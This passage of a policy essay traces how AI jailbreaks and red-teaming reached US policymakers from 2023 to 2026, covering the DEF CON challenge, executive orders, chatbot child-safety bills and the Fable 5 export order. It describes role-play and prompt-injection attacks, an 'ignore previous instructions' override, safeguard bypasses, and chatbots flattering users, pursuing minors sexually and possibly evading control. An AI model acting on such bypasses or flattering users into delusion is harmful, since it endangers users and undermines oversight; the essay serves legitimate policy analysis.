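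One hearing is a small sample, and this subcommittee's job was to oversee privacy, technology and the law. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers all six hearings the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

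Participants believed that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with the country's values and interests, which Leach calls AI nationalism. Senators often dropped the industry's caveats. For example, Altman had said that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but at the next hearing Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that these beliefs drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as automated scams and environmental damage.

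If Leach is right, optimism and rivalry with China did more than any fear of hackers to limit what senators thought they could do about AI. But the study was not designed to test the claim about jailbreaks. Leach did not count references to jailbreaks, misuse or loss of control, so we cannot tell from the themes how much time each received. One person, with a declared interest in industry influence, did the coding, and there is no check on whether another coder would have found the same themes. The paper also puts industry representatives at "ten of sixteen" participants, although its own witness list has 21 names.

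One of Leach's examples is relevant to loss of control. At a later hearing Blumenthal, who had taken the extinction warning to be about jobs, thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". By then the subcommittee had invited Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The change in witnesses is a more obvious explanation for Blumenthal's interest than anything circulating online.

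### From viral posts to DEF CON

The easiest link to trace between viral jailbreaks and government action is DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. In March 2023 Sven Cattell, who founded the convention's AI Village, and Austin Carson, who ran the nonprofit SeedAI, helped lead a workshop at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, where they invited community college students to hack an AI model. US officials noticed the idea, and Carson told O'Brien that the conversations grew into a proposal for a public test of language models. The White House announced the test in May.

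The organisers of the red-teaming event cited viral posts as part of the case for holding it. Rumman Chowdhury, the lead coordinator, complained of a "scattershot approach where people find stuff, it goes viral on Twitter". She said a company might then fix the problem if it was bad enough or if the person who posted it was influential. The organisers wanted thousands of people to look for flaws systematically and report them to the developers. AI Village's announcement listed jailbreaks among the new problems, along with hallucinations, bias and a sudden leap in what the models could do.

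But the proposal drew on earlier work. Chowdhury had helped bring a competition for finding algorithmic bias to the AI Village in 2021. The organisers based the new tests on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and dealt with bias, privacy and transparency. This largely fits Kingdon's model. Viral jailbreaks helped create an opening, and people who already had a method and a set of principles used that opening and decided what the event would be about.

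The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describe the 21 challenges participants could choose from. In most, the task was to make a model produce false information or biased statements. Other tasks were to extract a hidden credit card number, obtain instructions for spying on someone, or get a model to grant administrator rights on a company network. None tested for loss of control. Two challenges specifically required prompt injection, meaning text that overrides a model's instructions, and the rules of two others banned it. The first two accounted for 1,321 of the 17,469 conversations, or less than 8 per cent.

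A total of 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days in August 2023. They submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702 of them, about 42 per cent, as successful. The accepted conversations made up 15.5 per cent of all conversations, including those that nobody submitted.

When the organisers published their full report in April 2024, journalists drew different lessons from it. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) led with the 15.5 per cent and treated it as a sign that attackers were winning. *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, a Washington Post story reprinted by ITPro Today, reported that chatbots were "rather hard to trick" into breaking their rules but very easy to lead into mistakes. Graders accepted 76 per cent of attempts to get faulty arithmetic and 61 per cent of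 attempts to get false geography, compared with 20 per cent of attempts to get a model to excuse human rights violations. Asking a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries.

The accounts even disagree about role-play, the trick behind both DAN and the grandma exploit. The Post story lists it among the familiar techniques that chatbots mostly resisted. The organisers' own summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists it among the successful ones, along with asking for a story. The figures in Axios partly explain the disagreement. Prompts that began "You are a" succeeded 9.8 per cent of the time, below the overall rate, while requests for a poem or fiction were among the most successful.

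Many failures needed no attacker. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot replied with details of Qatar's iron reserves, although the country is not a significant producer. The organisers of the event, the largest public jailbreaking event of the period, concluded that innocent users could mislead a model by accident. One of them, Chowdhury, thought regulators should perhaps pay less attention to elaborate prompt hacks and more to how chatbots reinforce their users' misconceptions. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the following year's event moved on from hunting for one-off prompts.

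The government's reading was closer to Chowdhury's than to Axios's. Alan Mislove, a White House science office official who had helped advise the organisers, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that outside testing could reveal problems of bias, discrimination and privacy as well as safety and security. NPR's coverage was similar. Shivaram's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) opened with a participant who was elated to have got a racist answer, because she was helping to engineer something fairer.

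This evidence suggests that the second link in the causal chain was weak in 2023. Officials saw thousands of attempts to break chatbots' rules but talked mostly about unfairness and falsehoods. Those concerns may count as content moderation in a broad sense, but they have little to do with bad actors. The evidence also gives little support to the rival reading, since nobody at the White House described the failures as a sign that models might pursue aims of their own.

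### The executive order and Bletchley

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, then the most ambitious American policy on AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with the risk that irresponsible use could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation". The same concerns had come up at the Senate hearing and DEF CON. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, reports that the order mentions red-teaming eight times.

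DEF CON may have made officials more comfortable with red-teaming, but the order could not have drawn on the organisers' full findings, which came out more than five months after it. Red-teaming also had other supporters. Altman had recommended it to the Senate in May, and the voluntary commitments the White House announced with AI companies that summer already included testing by outside experts.

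The order's most demanding rules covered what it called dual-use foundation models. These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text gives three examples of such risks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
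- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- allowing the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse. Evasion of human control is close to loss of control, although the wording could also cover a person who uses a model to hide from regulators. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses. Someone who had seen safeguards fail might write such a rule, but it is weak evidence that viral posts influenced the drafting, because specialists had known for years that safeguards fail.

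Companies developing such models had to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. (The Post story says they had to run the tests, but the order only required them to report the results.) Until officials wrote detailed guidance, the reports had to cover any tests a company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. When Kennedy asked about extinction, Altman had named self-replication as something to test for. That doesn't prove the drafters got the idea from him, but it shows that a remedy associated with loss of control could get from a hearing about deepfakes and jobs into federal policy within six months.

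Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. They agreed that substantial risks might come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, by the British aerospace and defence trade body ADS, adds that the countries were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Those areas fit misuse better than loss of control. A commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. Still, governments as different as those of the United States and China had agreed to name both misuse and control as sources of risk.

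Concern about misuse and concern about loss of control therefore seem to have risen together, at least in official texts. The Blueprint of October 2022 was organised around principles such as privacy, transparency and protection from discrimination. A year later, the executive order added AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, as well as AI evading human control. If viral jailbreaks drew attention away from loss of control in this period, they did not do so enough to keep it out of the two most prominent government statements on AI.

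This comparison cannot show what would have happened without the jailbreaks. GPT-4 and the open letter on a pause came out in the same months, and Hawley asked all three witnesses about the letter in May. Either could have raised concern about loss of control enough to hide any decrease the jailbreaks caused. Misuse may also have gained more attention than loss of control did, since it accounts for two of the order's three examples and for most of what the Bletchley governments singled out. Loss of control can receive a smaller share of attention and still get more than before, as in the example of the hearing hours.

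The order lasted less than 15 months before President Donald Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called the Biden policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and said the goal was American leadership in AI. The repeal removed the reporting rules on both biological weapons and self-replication. It seems to reflect the attachment to innovation and national advantage that Leach found in the Senate much more than a shift from one AI risk to another. A 2026 order concerned largely with cybersecurity brought back some of the old order's tasks in a similar form.

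## Did jailbreaks cause regulators to treat chatbot safety as content moderation?

After Trump's repeal, chatbots that talk to children were one AI issue that both parties in Congress worked on. Senator Hawley's subcommittee on crime spent much of the 2025–26 Congress on online harm to children, including harm from chatbots, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Some of the resulting proposals are content moderation, since they set rules about what material a service may show people. But jailbreaks had very little to do with these proposals. In most of the cases that alarmed lawmakers, the chatbot had responded to ordinary messages or behaved as its company's policy allowed.

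### What the chatbots had done

On September 16, 2025, three parents told Hawley's subcommittee about their sons. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine had each lost a son to suicide. The third, who testified as Jane Doe, had a son in residential care after he harmed himself. Nobody mentions jailbreaks in the spoken part of the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

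Garcia and Doe described chatbots from Character.AI, an app whose characters keep up a relationship with the user. By their accounts, neither boy had to trick the chatbot. Garcia said her son's chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. Hawley, who had seen the messages to Doe's son, said the boy had resisted sexual conversation and the chatbot had kept trying. This was closer to the reverse of a jailbreak, in which a user pushes a model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

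Raine's case is harder to classify. In his written testimony, also titled *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), he said that ChatGPT showed his son Adam hotline messages but kept validating his darkest thoughts. The family sued OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company replied in court in November 2025 that Adam had deliberately worked around ChatGPT's safety filters by disguising his intentions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

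If OpenAI is right, the case involved a jailbreak in the strict sense, since a jailbreak doesn't require a hostile user. The family's lawyer told Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication, that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". But the family's own complaint said that simple workarounds could defeat the safeguards (EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*), so the two sides partly agree on the facts but disagree about who is to blame.

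OpenAI's argument could not have inspired the main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, because Hawley introduced that bill on chatbots and minors on October 28, four weeks before OpenAI's court filing. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, describes the bill as a response to cases of chatbots grooming children and driving them to suicide.

One demonstration of bypassing a safeguard did reach the Senate. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to senators after the hearing, Raine cited a Washington Post column whose author had gotten past ChatGPT's new parental controls in minutes. But the column came out two weeks after the hearing, and it concerned parents' settings, not the model's refusals.

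At the hearing, Raine argued that OpenAI could make ChatGPT shut down conversations about self-harm, because it already shuts down some politically sensitive ones and "you cannot work around it". This argument for a content rule depends on filters working, which someone impressed by jailbreaks would have had more reason to doubt.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that described "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable. *Uncommon bonds* (Chalfant, 2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document, which the company later removed. If the document was real policy, a chatbot that flirted with a child was doing what Meta allowed, without a jailbreak or malfunction.

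This story clearly prompted official action. Hawley opened an investigation that month because of the reports (Senator Hawley's office, *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*, 2025). Senator Brian Schatz led a bipartisan letter to Meta. Two days after the parents testified, Hawley also demanded documents from OpenAI (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*, 2025). No viral jailbreak can be linked as clearly to the making of these rules.

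Companies, rather than the senators, suggested that somebody had manipulated the chatbots. Months before the hearing, Meta had dismissed a Wall Street Journal report about sexual conversations with minors by calling the use it described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Senator Blackburn read this aloud and rejected it. If jailbreaks had led these senators to see AI risk mainly as misuse, we would expect them to blame malicious users. They blamed the companies, and Hawley said the motive was profit.

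The hearing did include results from staged tests. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described tests in which researchers messaged Meta's chatbot from accounts set up as 14-year-olds. When the messages obviously referred to suicide, only about one conversation in five triggered appropriate help. The researchers used messages a troubled teenager might really send, so this red-teaming tested ordinary use rather than resistance to attack.

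A House subcommittee discussed chatbots and mental health on November 18, after months of headlines. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittee seeks answers to mental health issues* that members worried about psychosis and suicide after long periods of use. Representative Yvette Clarke spoke of "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot lead to distorted beliefs or delusions. The timing fits the agenda-setting account, in which news coverage influences what policymakers address, but this coverage was about people who had relied on chatbots too much, not jailbreaks.

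The case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, comes closest to fitting the misuse-centred view. Around the start of 2026, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. This was misuse, because the users often plainly intended harm, but they generally asked directly, without a jailbreak. Company policy also played a part, since Grok's developer, xAI, had offered a "spicy" mode for sexual material since August 2025. xAI later restricted the editing of real people's pictures, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

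In the Grok case, then, officials treated an AI system as a source of forbidden content without a jailbreak prompting them to. That January the Senate passed a bill letting people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Senators had introduced it in 2025, before the controversy, so the controversy may have helped it pass but was not where the idea of a right to sue came from. Mollenkamp reports that the House had not taken up the bill by mid-November 2026.

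### Content, age limits and product design

Several people at the 2025 hearing denied that they wanted content moderation. Blumenthal compared AI to a toaster or a car and said the issue was "not about censorship" but about a defective product. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said "It's not the content" and blamed the programming that keeps children engaged and makes them think they are talking to a human.

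These statements are evidence against the claim, but they deserve somewhat less weight because rules about speech are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than rules about defective products. Blumenthal mentioned that companies were already using the First Amendment as a defence. A senator who wanted to keep certain words off children's screens would therefore have good legal reasons to talk about product safety, such as car brakes, instead. The measures themselves are better evidence, and they are mixed.

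| Measure | What it mainly targets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | Outputs to minors, access by age, disclosure | Senate committee approved it in April 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Outputs, disclosure, reminders to take breaks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's S 9051 | Access by age | Legislature passed it in June 2026 |
| Federal bill on unauthorised deepfakes | Removal of content | Senate committee approved it in June 2026 |
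| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Information about design, testing and business models | Opened in September 2025 |
| Letters from state attorneys general | Outputs to children, flattering design | Sent in August and December 2025 |

The deepfake bill is the clearest case of content moderation. It would require online platforms to take down AI images of people who had not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). New York's bill would instead stop companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 and let the state's attorney general fine them up to $25,000 per violation, Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports.

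The GUARD Act combines all three approaches. In the text that the U.S. Congress published after the committee vote, the rules on outputs are criminal offences with fines of up to $250,000. One offence would apply to a company that offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. Another covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves or commit violence. This second offence might not cover an answer that a teenager extracted with a jailbreak, because the wording describes a chatbot urging a minor, and in a jailbreak the user urges the chatbot.

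The bill's age limit goes further than its content rules, because it would bar minors from AI companions even if the companions never produced anything harmful. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. The bill also has design rules that cover users of all ages. A chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional.

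The label for such a bill depends on which part one reads. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act*, an entry in a database of technology policy, classifies the ban on sexual content as "Content moderation", but someone who started with the age checks would more naturally call the bill a rule about access. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports civil liberties groups' objection that the bill's language is too broad.

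California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates both the content and the design of companion chatbots. Its content rules require operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to take steps to keep the chatbots from showing sexual images to users the operators know are minors. A design rule requires reminders every three hours that tell those users to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. The law does not generally ban minors from using companion chatbots.

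The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is about chatbot design more than content. The agency asked seven companies how they build, test, make money from and safeguard their chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The agency used a power that does not require it to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The content rules and age limits probably came more from the long fight over social media than from jailbreaks, as did the senators' worries in 2023. Blumenthal and Blackburn had been working for about three years on the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a duty of care towards children. Blumenthal told the hearing that the Senate had once passed it by 91 votes to 3, and suggested adding chatbot measures to it. Durbin recalled his campaign against tobacco companies and proposed letting victims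 sue. The senators proposed remedies they already had ready, as Kingdon's model predicts.

Even so, Congress has made slow progress. The House passed its own child-safety package in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). There is no report of a full Senate vote on the GUARD Act.

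States have moved faster, and companies have tried to influence the resulting legislation. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes technology companies seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Such lobbying may affect whether a law covers general-purpose chatbots or only companion apps, regardless of what first drew legislators to the subject.

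### When flattery is the fault

The chatbot cases so far are evidence against the idea that jailbreaks produced the rules. They also suggest that content rules can be relevant to misalignment, since some of the harms may be alignment failures, especially where a chatbot flatters users and agrees with their delusions.

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a model can learn to please users when the developer wanted it to help them. The coin-collecting agent described earlier went wrong in a similar way. In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, so the company evidently did not want that much flattery. The Decoder reports that one of OpenAI's developers called the model insufficiently aligned.

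Critics of the industry often say the behaviour is deliberate. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, from a group that campaigns against harmful technology, argues that companies use human-like design and high levels of flattery to cultivate a false closeness with users. Hawley said much the same at the hearing. If they are right, the fault lies in the developers' aims, and the chatbots' behaviour is misaligned with users' interests but not with what the developers intended.

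The right explanation may vary by company. Internal test results and business plans like those the Federal Trade Commission requested could help to identify it. The explanations could also both be partly true, since a company might reward engagement without wanting its customers to become delusional.

A content rule can miss the underlying fault. Torney told senators that when his team presented AI models with symptoms of psychosis, the models did things like call the supposed ability to predict the future "truly remarkable". A filter for sexual material or encouragement of self-harm would let that reply through, and an age limit would not protect an adult who received it. Raine similarly said he would not want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old the way one had spoken to his son. He was in effect asking for alignment when he said he wanted chatbots to have "some sense of morality built into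 them".

A content rule might still lead to better training, because developers can choose how to comply. A company facing large fines could retrain a model to stop encouraging despair, which might also make it less likely to encourage delusions. One GUARD Act provision comes close to requiring such training directly, since developers would have to program chatbots not to respond deceptively when a user asks whether they are human. But under the age limit, companion apps could comply more cheaply by excluding minors and leaving the model as it is.

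Some people have used the concern about children to argue for wider safeguards. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for independent audits. After the September hearing, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that child-safety advocates and people working on AI safety were finding more common ground. Chalfant reports that in the same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was "truly irresponsible" to oppose transparency and guardrails while such allegations were growing. These are small signs that attention to chatbots can help the case for alignment work instead of displacing it.

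The GUARD Act itself gives regulators little room to regulate AI systems more broadly. Its first version let the US attorney general issue any regulations needed to carry it out. The version the committee approved bars those regulations from addressing the development or general operation of AI systems beyond what the bill already covers.

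## What did US officials do when jailbreaks reached them in 2026?

Jailbreaks had little to do with the chatbot rules for children, but in 2026 two cases that officials called jailbreaks reached the upper levels of the US government. In April, House members typed requests into altered models at a closed session on Capitol Hill. In June, the Commerce Department restricted one of the most capable models on the market a day after officials heard that researchers had got past its safeguards. Officials talked about bad actors in both cases, which fits the claim, but many of them had been worried about bad actors for months beforehand.

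### The House demonstration

The Homeland Security Committee held the April 22 session with NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, and opened it to all House members. According to Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks*, researchers Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session, while NCITE students and members of Congress entered the prompts. They used American and foreign models with their refusals removed. The presenters hid the models' names.

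Afterwards members talked about the people who might use such models. Representative Gabe Evans said the session showed what happens when someone takes the guardrails off and asks how to make a nuclear bomb. Pfluger told reporters that Congress, the executive branch and industry had to work together to "keep kids safe", Axios reported, and Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". None of the members reporters quoted mentioned AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. They had little reason to, since lawmakers who attended told Politico the session was largely about how bad actors could get help with terrorism. In Entman's terms, the organisers had presented both the problem and who was to blame for it. The House Homeland Security Committee then republished Politico's story under a line about seeing "inside the adversary's playbook".

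Pfluger, at least, held this view long before the demonstration, so for him it illustrated a concern he already had. Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), a newsletter issue about the briefing, reports that the same committee had passed his Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act the previous autumn. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess terrorism threats involving generative AI each year. In March 2026, a month before the session, Pfluger asked the GAO to assess how extremists could weaponise generative AI and AI agents. The demonstration may have made him more impatient and may have changed the minds of colleagues with no such record, but remarks to reporters on the way out of the room can't establish either.

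Garbarino's later comments suggest that a demonstration in May stayed with him more than the April session. In late June, at an event run by the news outlet Punchbowl, he said cybersecurity was his "number one concern" about AI. His example was Anthropic's May demonstration of its Mythos model to the committee. He said the presenters told the model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, which it did, and that it could then find and fix the flaw. The excerpts in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) do not include the kidnapping answer that had made headlines in April.

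The model's own developer presented the May demonstration, so it did not depend on a jailbreak. Garbarino concluded from it that defenders should get access to such models quickly, so that they could patch their systems before an attack. Seeing an altered chatbot plan a kidnapping would not lead to that conclusion. He also wanted guardrails and a government role in testing, and he didn't want AI development to slow down.

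### What other members feared a week earlier

On April 16, six days before the NCITE session, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a much wider set of fears. Representative Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would set guardrails and imagined the house on fire ten years later. John McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces use lethal force because it had judged the action immoral, which from the military's point of view would be close to misalignment.

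One of the invited experts, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Crane's colleagues that he didn't think AI would kill people. But he urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, saying people need to know much more about how the models work. Such research would help against misalignment at least as much as against misuse. Other members brought up sensitive government data, pornographic deepfakes and AI's energy use, and many were anxious about Mythos.

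Reporters quoted different members from the two sessions, and the organisers had set different subjects, so the sessions are not good evidence of a shift within a week from existential fear to fear of terrorists. It would be evidence of crowding out if Crane or Frost had stopped talking about catastrophe after seeing an altered model, but neither account records whether they attended on April 22. The roundtable does show that some House members were worried about AI destroying humanity, even though Congress was also hearing a great deal about hackers that month.

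### Why Mythos Preview alarmed Washington

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the general public. The model could find previously unknown security flaws, some in code that human experts had studied for decades, and link several into a complete attack without help (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). It was also the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability, according to Kahn (2026, *‘Fix this code’*). Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws, and then to about 40 more.

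Officials reacted within weeks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the administration's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. In the same week as the NCITE session, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Homeland Security Committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new cyber models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show advanced models to the government before release.

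Access to Mythos became a source of mistrust. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of those was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

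Relations between US officials and Anthropic were already bad because of a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was fighting that label in court. So by early June, before a jailbreak had reached them, officials already feared Anthropic's model, many of them distrusted the company, and the NSA was recommending a remedy.

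### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted partners, but much stronger safeguards. When a user asked about a sensitive subject such as hacking or biological weapons, the system passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they told him to take it to Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House*, quote a person familiar with Amazon's side who said the company was responding to the administration's request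 for feedback. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a third version, from the Financial Times, in which Jassy discussed only broader concerns about AI.

The jailbreak could have changed officials' minds if Amazon found it by chance. But if officials had asked Amazon to look for one, they already suspected that the safeguards were weak, and the jailbreak confirmed it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether the discovery or the request came first. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

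On Friday, June 12, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called the company at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that the bypass was narrow.

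At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

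### The government's reasons and its critics

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and they are not fully consistent. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a letter that did not explain why the restrictions were necessary but cited laws on civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Reuters, reports that officials said they feared Chinese and Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. In both accounts, the danger comes from foreign adversaries.

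David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, put more weight on the jailbreak and on Anthropic's response to it. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way to bypass the guardrails, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company's attitude. People close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the first call included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. A week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see the company as a security threat (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026).

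Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the most formal explanation of the order in July, when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

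Members of both parties objected to the process. Representative Pramila Jayapal complained about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks said the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. These objections were about how much power one official should have over one company, not about misuse or misalignment.

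Lawyers doubted the order was lawful. The department regularly sends chip companies private letters telling them they need a licence to sell to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

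Others thought Anthropic was partly to blame. In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Uren (2026) argues that the company dismissed a concern it should have taken seriously, and that the government relied on phone calls from a chief executive instead of a proper assessment. Mowshowitz considers the government's case nonsense, but he thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards, because a future request might have better grounds.

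### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers reported that they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The dispute is over how much these results matter.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and already known. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing that other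 products didn't already offer.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and only someone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that the order took a valuable tool away from defenders.

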